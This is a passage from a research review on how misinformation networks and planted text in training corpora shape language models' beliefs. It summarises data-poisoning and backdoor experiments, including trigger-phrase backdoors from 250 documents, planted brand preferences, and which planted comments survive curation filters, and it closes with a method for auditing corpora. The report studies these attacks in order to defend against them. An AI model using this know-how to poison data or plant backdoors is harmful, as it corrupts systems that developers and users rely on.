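The 55.6% is also an exception to the main finding. A table with one entry is a single coherent rule, since it adds the same number to the product every time, yet the truth had an advantage over it at all four model sizes. The advantage was larger in the smaller models, reaching 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters, and length can't explain it. This rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct. Krestnikov has no measured explanation beyond that, so the experiments do not show that every consistent falsehood does as well as the truth.

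When Krestnikov added steps that checked an answer using another area of mathematics, models favoured the truth over a coherent false rule in 61 to 71% of pairs, compared with 47 to 51% without the checks. Krestnikov reports only pair accuracy for this test, so the result is at most a hint that models are less likely to favour a falsehood that conflicts with other material in the corpus. The bridge network has few such conflicts, because its writers also changed the biography and the centenary.

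All of these results come from one author, and nearly all from synthetic mathematics. The largest model, with 3.08 billion parameters, is small by current standards, and the larger models were trained on less than half of their corpus, in a single pass. The preference against random errors may also depend on the model's design, since a model with 413 million parameters and an older architecture barely showed it, at 51.2%. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. The finding most relevant to misinformation networks is that models learned several coherent falsehoods about as well as the truth when each appeared equally often. It is also the best supported, because it recurred in two mathematical corpora, in altered Wikipedia text and in models of very different sizes.

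### When the falsehood is more common

When a misinformation network copies itself, false documents will often outnumber true ones. Krestnikov varied the ratio of false to true solutions for the smallest model, using one coherent false rule. With equal numbers, the model preferred the false answer in 53% of pairs. This rose to 72% at a ratio of 60 to 40. At 80 to 20, the same ratio as the forty false and ten true documents about the bridge, it reached 90%.

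These are percentages of pairs, not the probabilities the model gave to false answers. A model that perfectly matched a 60-to-40 corpus would give every false answer a probability of 0.6 and so prefer it in every pair. The 72% therefore reflects how the model's preference varied across problems.

Making random errors more common had a different effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that followed frequency would give the right answer a 20% probability. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%. The remaining 64% was spread over about eight wrong answers per problem, so the right answer could still easily be the most probable.

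Some evidence suggests that proportions also matter in models that have already been through ordinary pretraining. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) describes an experiment in which Churina and colleagues continued the pretraining of Qwen 2.5 models on corpora with increasing shares of false claims. The number of beliefs that flipped rose sharply with the share. Absolute numbers matter too, because a claim can outnumber its rivals and still appear too rarely for a model to learn it.

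### Signs of a reliable source

Unlike Krestnikov's right and wrong solutions, documents in a real corpus carry signs of who wrote them, and a model could in principle use these signs. If one website usually agrees with other text and another usually doesn't, the first is more useful for predicting the rest of the corpus. Learning this difference would then lower the model's loss, even if the model had no notion of truth.

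Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with a model of 2.8 billion parameters. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings. Some training documents stated which person a string stood for, and others contained questions and answers about that person. Each identifying statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag always matched the questions and answers, and statements with the second never did. For example, if a statement with the first tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the other documents would describe xyz as a queen.

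In a second stage of training, the model received statements about new strings, again with the two tags but without any questions. Afterwards it answered questions about the new strings better when their statements had carried the reliable tag. The model had therefore learned differently from new documents depending on how reliable their apparent source had been. In a variant where the reliable tag was right for only 95% of the people, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a statement fitted the other documents. If this carries over to real corpora, a source that is almost always right could make a model more likely to learn its rare mistakes.

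The effect was small, and some of the details are puzzling. It disappeared when the person's name did not come last in the statement. On direct questions about who a string stood for, a new tag with no track record did better than the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found signs that training had aligned the weight changes from reliable statements with those from the matching questions, but they have no conclusive explanation. They used only artificial data, though the effect grew with model size and appeared in several model families.

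In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether features of ordinary text, such as style and spelling, affect which of two conflicting claims a model favors. They invented 1,000 people, wrote two conflicting biographies of each in different styles, and finetuned Llama 2 7B on both. When one biography was written like a newspaper and the other like a novel, the model gave the newspaper's version the higher probability in 64% of test statements. It favored newspaper style over social media style in 61%, and good spelling over poor spelling in 60%. It favored newspapers and scientific reports equally. Each person had only two biographies, so wrong answers that differed from one another did not inflate these figures.

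Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal text because it tends to agree with the rest of a corpus, and tested this by changing which sources had support. They made up two sets of newspaper names. For one group of invented people, neutral documents repeating the first set's facts outnumbered those repeating the second set's by up to nine to one. The model then also favoured the first set for another group of people, for whom each set had just one document and no support. It showed no such preference when both sets had equal support. When they applied the same method to style, equal support erased the model's preference for newspapers over novels, and nine-to-one support for the novels reversed it.

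This result matters for misinformation networks because the supporting documents were not independent. Each reworded the same invented record, yet they still led the model to favour the source they agreed with. So a model may seem to favour reliable sources when it has only learned which sources other documents repeat. Li and colleagues finetuned models on invented biographies and did not test whether the same thing happens in pretraining.

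Slocum and colleagues more recently found that the apparent standing of a source made little difference. Their synthetic documents named well-known people and institutions, fictional ones or none at all, and the models took up the false claims about equally well. Consistency across the documents mattered more. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier studies. All of the synthetic documents supported the same claim, so the new data contained no conflicting sources. Krasheninnikov's tags and Li's newspapers had also built up track records during training, which a name inserted into a document lacks.

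### Truthful and untruthful writers

Learning each source's track record separately would be slow, and many sources write too little to have one. Joshi, Rando and colleagues proposed that models instead group writers into "personas" (*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, 2023). If truthful writers share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, a model can place a new writer in the truthful group and predict that writer's statements on other topics.

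Joshi and colleagues tested this with invented arithmetic symbols, each of which had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction. They picked one meaning of each symbol at random as the true one. In the first setup, some simulated writers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every symbol, while others used it at most 20% of the time. A small model trained on their equations then had to predict how other writers would use a symbol it had never seen them use. It predicted the true meaning for writers who had been truthful on the other symbols and the false meaning for writers who had been untruthful.

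In the second setup, every writer whom the model saw using all the symbols was truthful about only some of them, with little overlap between writers. The model still saw a true use of every symbol, but it no longer extended truthfulness to new cases. It even predicted the false meaning for the most truthful new writer, because the most similar writer in its training data had used that meaning. The model learned which writers belonged together. It cannot have recognised truth as such, because the "true" meanings were arbitrary.

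Joshi and colleagues also found signs of such groups in a real model, Alpaca. They finetuned it on true answers to questions about common misconceptions, then asked it about unrelated misconceptions. The share of answers that people judged truthful rose from 32% to 58%. Finetuning on false answers reduced it to 7%. The training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions, so the model must have learned something more general. It may have learned a truthful persona, or just a habit of answering "no", which is often correct because many of the questions rest on a false assumption.

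Later work supports the idea that models can learn from which statements appear together. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a very small model on data in which true statements appeared with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Over a longer period, its internal activations came to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict the text that followed.

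Grouping of this kind could protect a model against a network of generally unreliable websites. The model could identify them by their errors on well-documented topics, then discount their claims about obscure ones. Grouping would help much less with the bridge. The tourist leaflet may be right about everything except the date, and the biographer who copied it may be a careful writer, so neither belongs to an untruthful group. This is an inference, because none of these experiments involved careful writers who had all copied the same mistake.

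In the arithmetic experiment, probes could also recover both the true and the false result from the model's activations, whichever kind of writer it was imitating. If larger models retain both answers too, a model that normally gives the right answer could still repeat a misinformation network's claim when a question resembles the network's own text.

### Do citations between false documents matter?

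False documents support one another most visibly through citation, but no published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of these citations in training data. Such an experiment would need two training corpora with the same claims, the same number of documents and almost the same wording. The false documents would cite one another in one corpus and unrelated texts in the other. If models trained on the two corpora gave the false claims different probabilities, the citations would be the cause.

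The closest experiments give a model several documents in a prompt. Metales and colleagues asked language models to judge claims about invented people after reading news reports. Phi4, a model with 14 billion parameters, accepted 21% of false claims after reading one report and 90% after reading three identical reports under different outlets' names. Llama 3.2's acceptance rate rose from 6% to 71%. A note that all three reports were reprints of one wire story did not significantly change either model's acceptance rate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims once the note was added. A model can therefore take a shared origin into account when the prompt states it, though not all models do.

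*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) also used prompts to test how models handle conflicts between sources of different standing. According to Metales and colleagues, it found that models prefer institutional sources but that repetition by a less credible source can reverse this preference. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) is more relevant because it attached real and fabricated citations to true and false claims. A citation made some model families less likely to accept a false claim and others more likely to accept it. If models respond so differently to citations in prompts, it is hard to guess how citations in training data affect them.

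Citations between false documents may affect what a model learns, but the reasons to expect this are all indirect. A writer who cites a false claim usually also states it, which adds another copy to the corpus. Citations may also make a model more likely to favour the cited source, if models learn to favour sources that other documents agree with, as they did in the experiments by Li and colleagues. In both cases, though, the effect might come entirely from the agreement between the documents, not from the citations themselves.

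Citations could matter less to a model than to a human reader. In Greenberg's medical network, a researcher could follow any of the 220,553 supportive paths, but a model in training does not follow references. It would encounter only the 636 supportive citations, as passages in favour of the claim. Until someone tests this experimentally, citations are better evidence of which documents belong to a network than of how strongly that network has affected a model.

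## How much false text it takes to change a model's answers

Researchers can plant a known amount of text in a corpus, train a model on it and check how the model's behaviour changes. The amount needed to change it varies widely between experiments. The lowest well-known figure is 250 documents, which were enough to implant a backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents to implant a false claim. In *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026), models gave the false answer less than a third of the time even when half of their new training texts supported it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues shifted models' preferences between companies with one planted token in 100,000.

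Much of the disagreement comes from what each team planted and how much other text stood against it.

| Experiment | What the team planted | Model size (parameters) | Dose | Competing true text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | A backdoor: gibberish after a trigger phrase | 600 million to 13 billion | 100, 250 or 500 documents in pretraining | Practically none, since ordinary text does not use the trigger | 100 documents failed; 250 and 500 worked at every size |
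| Slocum and colleagues | False claims, one at a time | 70 billion | 500 to 40,000 documents in finetuning | None among the new documents, but the model often knew better already | Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, later for implausible claims |
| Churina and colleagues | Wrong answers to questions about 52 well-known facts | 0.5 to 7 billion | 10, 50, 90 or 100% of the new texts | The rest of the new texts, plus what the model already knew | False answer in 5–9% of cases at 10%, 27–33% at 50%, over 55% at 90% and above |
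| Graf and colleagues | A preference for one company over a rival | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1% of pretraining tokens | Ordinary web text about both companies | Preference rose by 3 to 21 percentage points, but only 1 to 7 remained after instruction tuning |

### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of ordinary text per parameter, mixed with documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. They measured the backdoor's effect with perplexity, which is higher the harder a text is to predict, and counted the backdoor as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of model size from that of corpus size. They ran each combination three times, for a total of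 72 models.

With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the backdoor never worked, so the threshold for this behaviour lies between the two. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model, but only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. If the proportion had mattered, the largest model should have been the hardest to backdoor. Souly and colleagues found much the same in finetuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to create a backdoor.

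The result is surprising given the learnability threshold that Chang and colleagues proposed. The largest model's corpus had roughly one poisoned document per billion tokens, so the model might well have forgotten each one before training reached the next. But a backdoor may be easier to learn than a fact. All 250 documents contained the same simple pattern, and the model only had to recognise one phrase and produce nonsense after it.

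We therefore can't take 250 as the number of documents that can install a false belief. The difference is in the training loss. Suppose k documents contain the trigger, and the model gives probability q to gibberish after the trigger. These documents contribute −k log q to the loss, which is smallest at q = 1. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding another billion of them would not change the best value of q. But they teach the model to write coherent text in general, so it has to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger as an exception, and 100 documents were apparently too few for that.

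The same reasoning applies to a false claim as to the bridge's wrong date. If k documents give the false answer to a question and m documents give the true one, the loss is smallest when the model gives the false answer a probability of k/(k + m). With 250 false documents, this is 0.96 if ten documents give the true answer, 0.2 if 1,000 do, and 0.0025 if 100,000 do. By this crude benchmark, what matters is the false share of the documents on the same question, rather than of the whole corpus.

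The formula can also be used to estimate how the benchmark changes as a corpus grows. Suppose a developer collects 20 times as much text, and the ten documents with the bridge's true opening date become 200. If the network still has only forty documents, the benchmark for 1871 falls from 0.8 to 0.17. If people keep copying the leaflet and the network also grows 20-fold, the benchmark stays at 0.8.

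Some false claims do resemble the trigger. Before Osmanovic Thunström invented bixonimania, nobody had any reason to write that the disease didn't exist, so nothing contradicted her first posts. The figure of a few hundred documents is therefore more worrying for made-up names and diseases than for the capital of France, although the backdoor experiment didn't test either kind of claim.

### When true and false texts compete

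Churina and colleagues varied the balance between true and false training texts. They chose 52 well-established facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest animal, and paired each with a plausible wrong answer, in this case the tiger. They then trained four Qwen 2.5 models further on texts that stated one answer or the other, written in styles such as an encyclopedia entry, a news report or a forum post.

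When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer in 5 to 9% of cases. At 50% false texts, the share rose to between 27 and 33%. At 90% and above, it exceeded 55%, peaking at about 64% in the 7-billion-parameter model. The abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50 to 100% false texts, but in the detailed results the share reaches that level only when at least 90% of the texts are false.

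Typically 25 to 35% of the answers matched neither candidate. With equal numbers of true and false documents, the right answer must have appeared in roughly a third to a half of cases, so it was probably still slightly more common than the false one. At the same ratio, Krestnikov's smallest model, which had no earlier knowledge, preferred the false answer in 53% of pairs. The Qwen models' original pretraining data included text about cheetahs, which would explain why the false documents changed their answers less easily.

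Churina and colleagues, however, report that answers about common, concrete facts shifted more than answers about specialised or dated ones. They don't explain the difference, and because they tested only 52 facts, it could come from the particular questions they picked.

The models' preferences also changed unevenly, staying stable for long stretches and then flipping towards the false answers within a short span of training. The suddenness may come partly from the measure, which counts an answer as flipped as soon as the false version becomes more probable, even if the gap closed slowly. Either way, a test that finds no change halfway through training gives little assurance that the model will still prefer the true answers at the end.

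When all the texts were false, the model's answers first shifted visibly after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues put this at about 100,000 tokens, but their settings allow up to 1,024 tokens per step, so the true figure could be as high as a million, which is still only about 20,000 per fact.

These low numbers probably don't carry over to ordinary training, because the models were trained only on texts about the chosen facts. Their scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell sharply, far more than in a control run without false texts. Late in training, some models could no longer explain their wrong answers without repeating themselves or breaking off. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how the balance of texts on a topic affects the answer, but not of how much false text would have the same effect in a normal corpus.

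### Plausible and implausible claims

Slocum and colleagues finetuned models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. Belief in the implanted claim typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. They tested no amounts in between, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range. By 10,000 documents, the model's answers mostly agreed with the more plausible claims, in both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Belief in the blatantly false claims kept increasing up to 40,000 documents.

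These figures are closer to the backdoor result when measured in tokens rather than documents. The 250 backdoor documents were longer, at about 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. The two experiments therefore differ by a factor of roughly 2 to 12 in tokens, compared with 8 to 40 in documents. Some gap is to be expected, because instilling a belief means changing the model's answers to many different questions.

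None of the synthetic documents contradicted the claim, so the main resistance came from what the model had learned before. Slocum and colleagues estimated this resistance by measuring the probability the original model assigned to the false answer. Across their 24 claims, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well the implanting worked on most of their tests. The model's 1-to-10 rating of each claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor. An auditor with a long list of suspicious claims and a clean earlier version of the model could use the same measurement to decide which claims to test first.

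The number of false documents can greatly understate the dose, because a model may train on each document many times. Slocum and colleagues used fewer documents but kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model trained on each one several times. This made little difference for the plausible claims. For one blatantly false claim, the rate of false answers fell from 80% to 50% when they used 2,000 documents instead of 40,000.

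Real corpora contain this kind of repetition. FineWeb, a large public corpus of web pages, was deduplicated only within each crawl, so a page that stays online can enter again with the next crawl. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb. Removing duplicates across all crawls would leave 58 million, so each article appears about twice on average. A count of distinct web pages would underestimate the dose from a network whose pages stay online for years.

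### Count or proportion

Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, which is something between a backdoor and a false fact. For each of three pairs of companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one of the two. They mixed 40 of these into the pretraining text and kept 20 for testing. A model then had to choose between two versions of an answer that differed only in which company they favoured.

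Models without planted text chose the company that the text favoured in 52 to 55% of cases, close to an even split. When planted text made up 0.1% of tokens, the highest dose, this rose to between 71 and 74% at every model size. At the lowest dose, 0.001%, the shift was 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest.

Graf and colleagues trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same proportion of planted text meant 20 times as many planted tokens for the largest model as for the smallest. Larger models may therefore seem more easily swayed when compared by proportion than when compared by number of planted tokens.

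| Model size (parameters) | Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens (approximate) | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Similar numbers of planted tokens produced similar shifts, even though the proportions differed by a factor of ten. Other results matched less closely. About 600,000 tokens shifted the 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11.2. Still, the number of planted tokens predicts the shift better than their proportion does, as it did for backdoors, even though there was no trigger here.

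This is the strongest evidence here that a fixed number of texts can be enough to change how a model answers ordinary questions. But almost nothing contradicted the preference. The web contains a great deal about Boeing and Airbus, but presumably little that settles which of them pilots prefer, and the clean models had no firm view. The benchmark k/(k + m) predicts that a fixed number of texts will be enough in such a case, because m is small and grows slowly.

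Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, since training corpora expand while the number of documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant. For false beliefs, this should hold only where true text on the subject doesn't grow as fast as the corpus. Every new crawl adds pages that give Paris as the capital of France, so a fixed batch of false pages becomes a smaller share of the text on that subject. The opening date of a minor bridge may get no new true pages in ten years, in which case the false pages' share would not shrink. Larger models may also learn more from each document, but this would apply to true documents as well as false ones.

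### What instruction tuning removes

Assistants go through post-training before people use them, so Graf and colleagues finetuned their models on ordinary conversations and safety examples, a common form of post-training called instruction tuning. None of this data contained the planted text.

After tuning, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its shift at the highest dose, falling from 18.6 to 7.4 points. The 709-million-parameter model kept about 4% and the 1.3-billion-parameter model about 14%. At the lowest dose, the largest model kept about a fifth of its shift, but that was only 2.3 points. With 20 test questions for each pair of companies, differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. A hundredfold increase in dose no longer had a clear effect on the largest model after tuning.

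Graf and colleagues also varied the format of the planted text at the highest dose. Before instruction tuning, all three formats shifted the models by 17 to 21 points. After tuning, the shifts in the two largest models ranged from −0.3 to 2.8 points, so the drop did not depend on one format.

Du and colleagues found that the internal maps of true and false statements hardly changed during post-training, which gave little reason to expect such a loss. Both results can be right. Instruction tuning may teach a model to answer questions about rival products more evenly, which would weaken a preference but not necessarily affect a date. The preference may also remain in the weights without showing up in a chat. Graf and colleagues compared only the probabilities of two answers, so their test can't show whether the preference is gone or hidden.

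Evidence on whether post-training removes backdoors is also mixed. Souly and colleagues did not test their backdoors against realistic post-training. In small additional tests, they trained models that had a backdoor for switching from English to German to answer German questions in English. One hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. However, these examples targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know which falsehood a model has learned cannot write equivalent ones. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, in which backdoors that made models produce gibberish survived post-training, while backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

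Slocum and colleagues added their documents after post-training, so no later training weakened the claim. Their figure of 2,000 to 10,000 documents may therefore underestimate how many it would take in pretraining, even before accounting for true text in the same corpus.

### Medical claims and state media

The experiments so far used gibberish, company preferences and invented or altered facts. Medicine is a harder test in one respect, because training corpora contain a great deal of good medical text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) planted false medical information in The Pile, a public training corpus, and found that even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients. Later writers usually quote a dose of 0.001% of the training tokens, the same as the lowest dose in the company experiment.

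The uneven coverage of medical topics in the corpus helps explain how such a small dose could matter. In the supplement to their study, Alber and colleagues count how often each topic appears. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. An amount of false text that would be negligible next to everything written about blood pressure could be a large part of the training text about one particular drug. Most of the medical material in The Pile comes from the research database PubMed, so its quality is fairly high, but that helps little with a drug that hardly appears in it.

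A model can also give more harmful answers without having acquired a false belief. NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, presents the study as an investigation of whether medical models are susceptible to misinformation. The study gives clearer evidence on that question than on how much false text it takes to change a model's answers.

According to Li, Haider and colleagues, a 2026 study by Waight and colleagues identified media coordinated by the Chinese state in multilingual training corpora. When Waight and colleagues continued a model's pretraining on this material, its answers became more favourable towards the Chinese government. This is direct evidence that political text nobody planted for an experiment can change a model's weights, which the tests of the Pravda network did not provide. However, this change is closer to a company preference than to a false fact, and it may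 be just as sensitive to post-training.

The amount of state media text in ordinary corpora depends heavily on the language. Li, Haider and colleagues found that state media made up 0.36% of the English pages in FineWeb in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Their definition includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Outlets under state editorial control accounted for 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025, or about 0.14% and 0.18% of all English pages. The controlled outlets' share of all English pages thus changed much less than their share of state media pages, which rose largely because independent outlets blocked web crawlers.

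Even 0.18% is more than the highest dose in the company experiment, but the two numbers are hardly comparable, because the dose for any single claim must be far smaller. The pages cover thousands of subjects, many of them accurately, and governments contradict one another. Russian and Ukrainian state media, for example, take opposite positions on Crimea.

State media supply a much larger share of the pages in languages with little text online. They account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages. Controlled outlets publish more than half of the Uyghur state media pages, or roughly one in ten of all Uyghur pages. These languages have fewer other pages to contradict a false claim. A model may also draw on what it learned from English text, but how much this helps is uncertain. Churina and colleagues found that false answers learned in English carried over only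 partly to Russian, where the models more often gave an unclear answer, and the same may be true of correct answers.

The size of the Pravda network is a poor guide to both the dose and the number of independent origins. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual model, cites the network's output of over 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone as a reason to filter Russian-language text with special care. That number is more than 14,000 times the 250 documents in the backdoor experiment, but the articles cover many stories in dozens of languages, and filters may remove much of the material before training. To estimate the dose of one Pravda claim, an auditor would have to count how many articles with that claim reached the corpus, and how many other documents in the corpus answer the same question differently.

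## Searching a corpus for misinformation networks

Most web pages never reach a training corpus. Developers extract the main text from each page, discard pages that look like junk and remove duplicates. They do this to raise the average quality of the text, but it also removes some false pages. An auditor looking for the false pages that remain should first work out what this curation misses.

### What ordinary curation lets through

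Graf and colleagues estimated how much text in public comments would survive curation. Comments make a useful test because strangers can add them to other people's pages, including reputable ones. The team worked with saved pages from a December 2025 collection by Common Crawl and posted nothing on live websites. They replaced real comments in their copies with planted ones and ran the results through the published tools for Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

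Their estimate multiplies three proportions:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. When software converted those pages to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments survived. Of the pages where the comments survived, 28.8% passed rule-based checks on features such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed an English-language filter, and 47.1% of the pages still left scored well enough on a quality classifier, so only 5.5% passed all three filters. A planted comment would therefore reach the corpus from about 0.13% of crawled pages, or one in 750.

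This estimate measures how exposed the corpus is, not how many real comments contain falsehoods. It may be too high, because saved pages don't show which sites moderate comments or block automated ones. In a related count by the same team, fewer than a quarter of pages with comments let people post without an account. For a multilingual corpus it may be too low, since the English filter alone removed about 60% of the pages that reached it. Graf and colleagues tested only one set of filters, and other developers use different ones.

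The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Because the filters score whole documents, a short false comment under a well-written article hardly changes the score. Removing duplicate documents made no difference either. False text could not enter the crawl through advertisements, because they load through scripts that Common Crawl's software does not run. The team found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the same crawl.

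Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on 300 pages with planted claims that one brand was better than another, and the claim survived in 65.3% of them. In a similar set of pages planted with strings of random characters, the strings survived in only 1.2%. The rate for false facts could differ, because brand comparisons are matters of opinion. A rewriting model might correct a well-known error but leave an obscure one.

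Rewriting also makes a later search harder because it can remove the shared wording that would have revealed copying. An auditor should therefore search the original pages if the developer has kept them.

### Why filters miss fluent falsehoods

A quality classifier learns from examples which words and phrases are typical of good text, such as encyclopedia articles or educational pages. It does not check whether statements are true, so two articles about the bridge that differ only in the opening date would get almost the same score.

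Duplicate removal can do worse than miss the error. Consider three sentences:

- A: "The bridge opened in 1871 after four years of work."
- B: "After four years of work, trains first crossed the river in 1871."
- C: "The bridge opened in 1884 after four years of work."

A common way to find near-duplicates is to compare runs of consecutive words. Together, A and B contain 15 different three-word runs and share 3 of them, or 20%. A and C contain 11 and share 5, or 45%. By this measure, A and C, which contradict each other, are more alike than A and B, which agree. Changing a single year in a 500-word page would leave about 99% of the runs shared. A near-duplicate filter would probably delete one of the two versions, and the method does not favour keeping the one with the right year.

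Filters that match longer stretches of text still remove many verbatim copies of the tourist leaflet. They leave paraphrases, which look more like independent reports than the copies did. Training does not correct for this, since the models in Krestnikov's experiments mostly learned consistent errors as readily as the truth.

### From documents to claims

To find a misinformation network, an auditor has to compare claims and work out where they came from. The search has seven steps:

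1. Extract the claims from each document.
2. Group the documents by claim.
3. Detect copying and paraphrase within each group.
4. Build a graph of links and citations.
5. Follow each claim back to its origins.
6. Check dates and site ownership.
7. Compare the claim with an outside reference.

To extract claims, the auditor must choose how finely to divide the text. Short passages are easy to produce but often contain several claims. A triplet such as "bridge / opened in / 1871" is easier to compare, but software has to interpret the sentence to produce one and can misread negation. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues found that their software tended to match "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" to the opposite statement, that aspirin may treat it, so they added a separate check for negative wording. Claims can also be implicit.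 An anniversary notice that puts the bridge's centenary in 1971 supports the false opening date without mentioning 1871.

Quotation causes a similar problem, because a page that debunks a claim also contains it. Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric's *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) followed news stories across 4,076 English-language sites. Among sites rated reliable, its method identified sciencebasedmedicine.org as the most influenced by anti-vaccine coverage. The site often quotes anti-vaccine claims to report on them. An auditor who counted its articles as support for those claims would mistake critics of a misinformation network for members of it.

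The extraction step should also record where on the page a claim appeared. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text so that developers can filter them differently. They have not tested the idea, but recording the location would at least stop an auditor from attributing readers' comments to the newspaper itself.

Grouping documents by claim usually relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Hanley and colleagues cut 29 million articles into 428 million passages of at most 100 words and grouped those whose similarity exceeded 0.50, out of a maximum of 1, into 146,212 stories. In a check of 30 stories, about 99% of the passages belonged where the software had put them.

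That check gives little information about how many passages the software left out. On a separate set of article pairs, the same model scored 0.79 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both wrong matches and missed ones. If the similarity threshold is too low, the software can group passages about two different bridges in the same town. If it is too high, the software splits a single network into several small groups, each of which may go unnoticed.

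A story is also a broader category than a claim. Passages for and against a vaccine can belong to the same story, so Hanley and colleagues used a second model to classify each passage's stance. Similarly, an auditor of factual claims should group documents first by the question they answer, such as when the bridge opened, and then by the answer they give. Without the first grouping, nobody would notice that ten documents give a different year from the forty that give 1871.

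Hanley and colleagues dropped every group in which a single site supplied at least half of the passages, because many of these groups contained only page headers or author biographies. That rule was sensible for tracing news between sites, but in a search for false claims it could remove a claim that one large site repeats on hundreds of pages.

This search takes considerable computing power. The grouping alone took the equivalent of 12 days on one high-end graphics processor, for a collection far smaller than a modern training corpus. An auditor may therefore have to begin with selected topics or a sample, but a sample can miss a small network. A random 1% sample would include none of the forty documents about the bridge roughly two times out of three.

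### Copies, links and citations

Once the documents are in groups, the auditor has to find out which ones copied from others. Verbatim copies are easy to detect by comparing runs of words. For paraphrases, shared mistakes are better evidence than shared facts, because independent writers who get the facts right will also agree. If the leaflet misspells the engineer's name and thirty other documents repeat the misspelling, they probably depend on the leaflet even if they have no sentence in common. The inference can fail because the same mistake can arise independently, as "vegetative electron microscopy" did from two separate origins.

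Merging sources too readily is also a mistake. Six official records may use the same stock phrase for the opening of a bridge because officials wrote that way. An auditor who treats the phrase as proof of copying will count six independent origins for the 1884 date as one.

Publication dates can help reveal copying when the wording does not. Hanley and colleagues used the NETINF algorithm, which uses the order in which sites publish many different stories to infer the pattern of copying that best explains it. A site that regularly publishes the same stories a few days after another site probably takes material from it. But the algorithm treats each site as having got a given story from exactly one other site in the collection. If two newspapers send their own reporters to the same press conference, it may therefore treat one as having copied the other.

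This method also struggles to distinguish outlets that originate stories from those that distribute them. The most influential source of stories in the study was Yahoo News, which mainly republishes reports from other outlets, so an auditor who stopped there would mistake a distributor for the origin.

The next step is to draw a graph, with documents as points and links, citations and suspected copying as arrows between them. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that researchers can build a link graph for much of the web. Its monthly graphs, built from Common Crawl data for October to December 2024, each have 45 to 51 million domains (whole sites, such as a newspaper's) and at least a billion links.

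They then trained models to predict whether a domain was credible. In the December graph, the best model that used only a site's text was right 73% of the time, and the best model that used only links was right 69%. Combining the two raised accuracy to about 84%, so links contain useful information that the text lacks. Adding data from earlier months raised accuracy to 85%.

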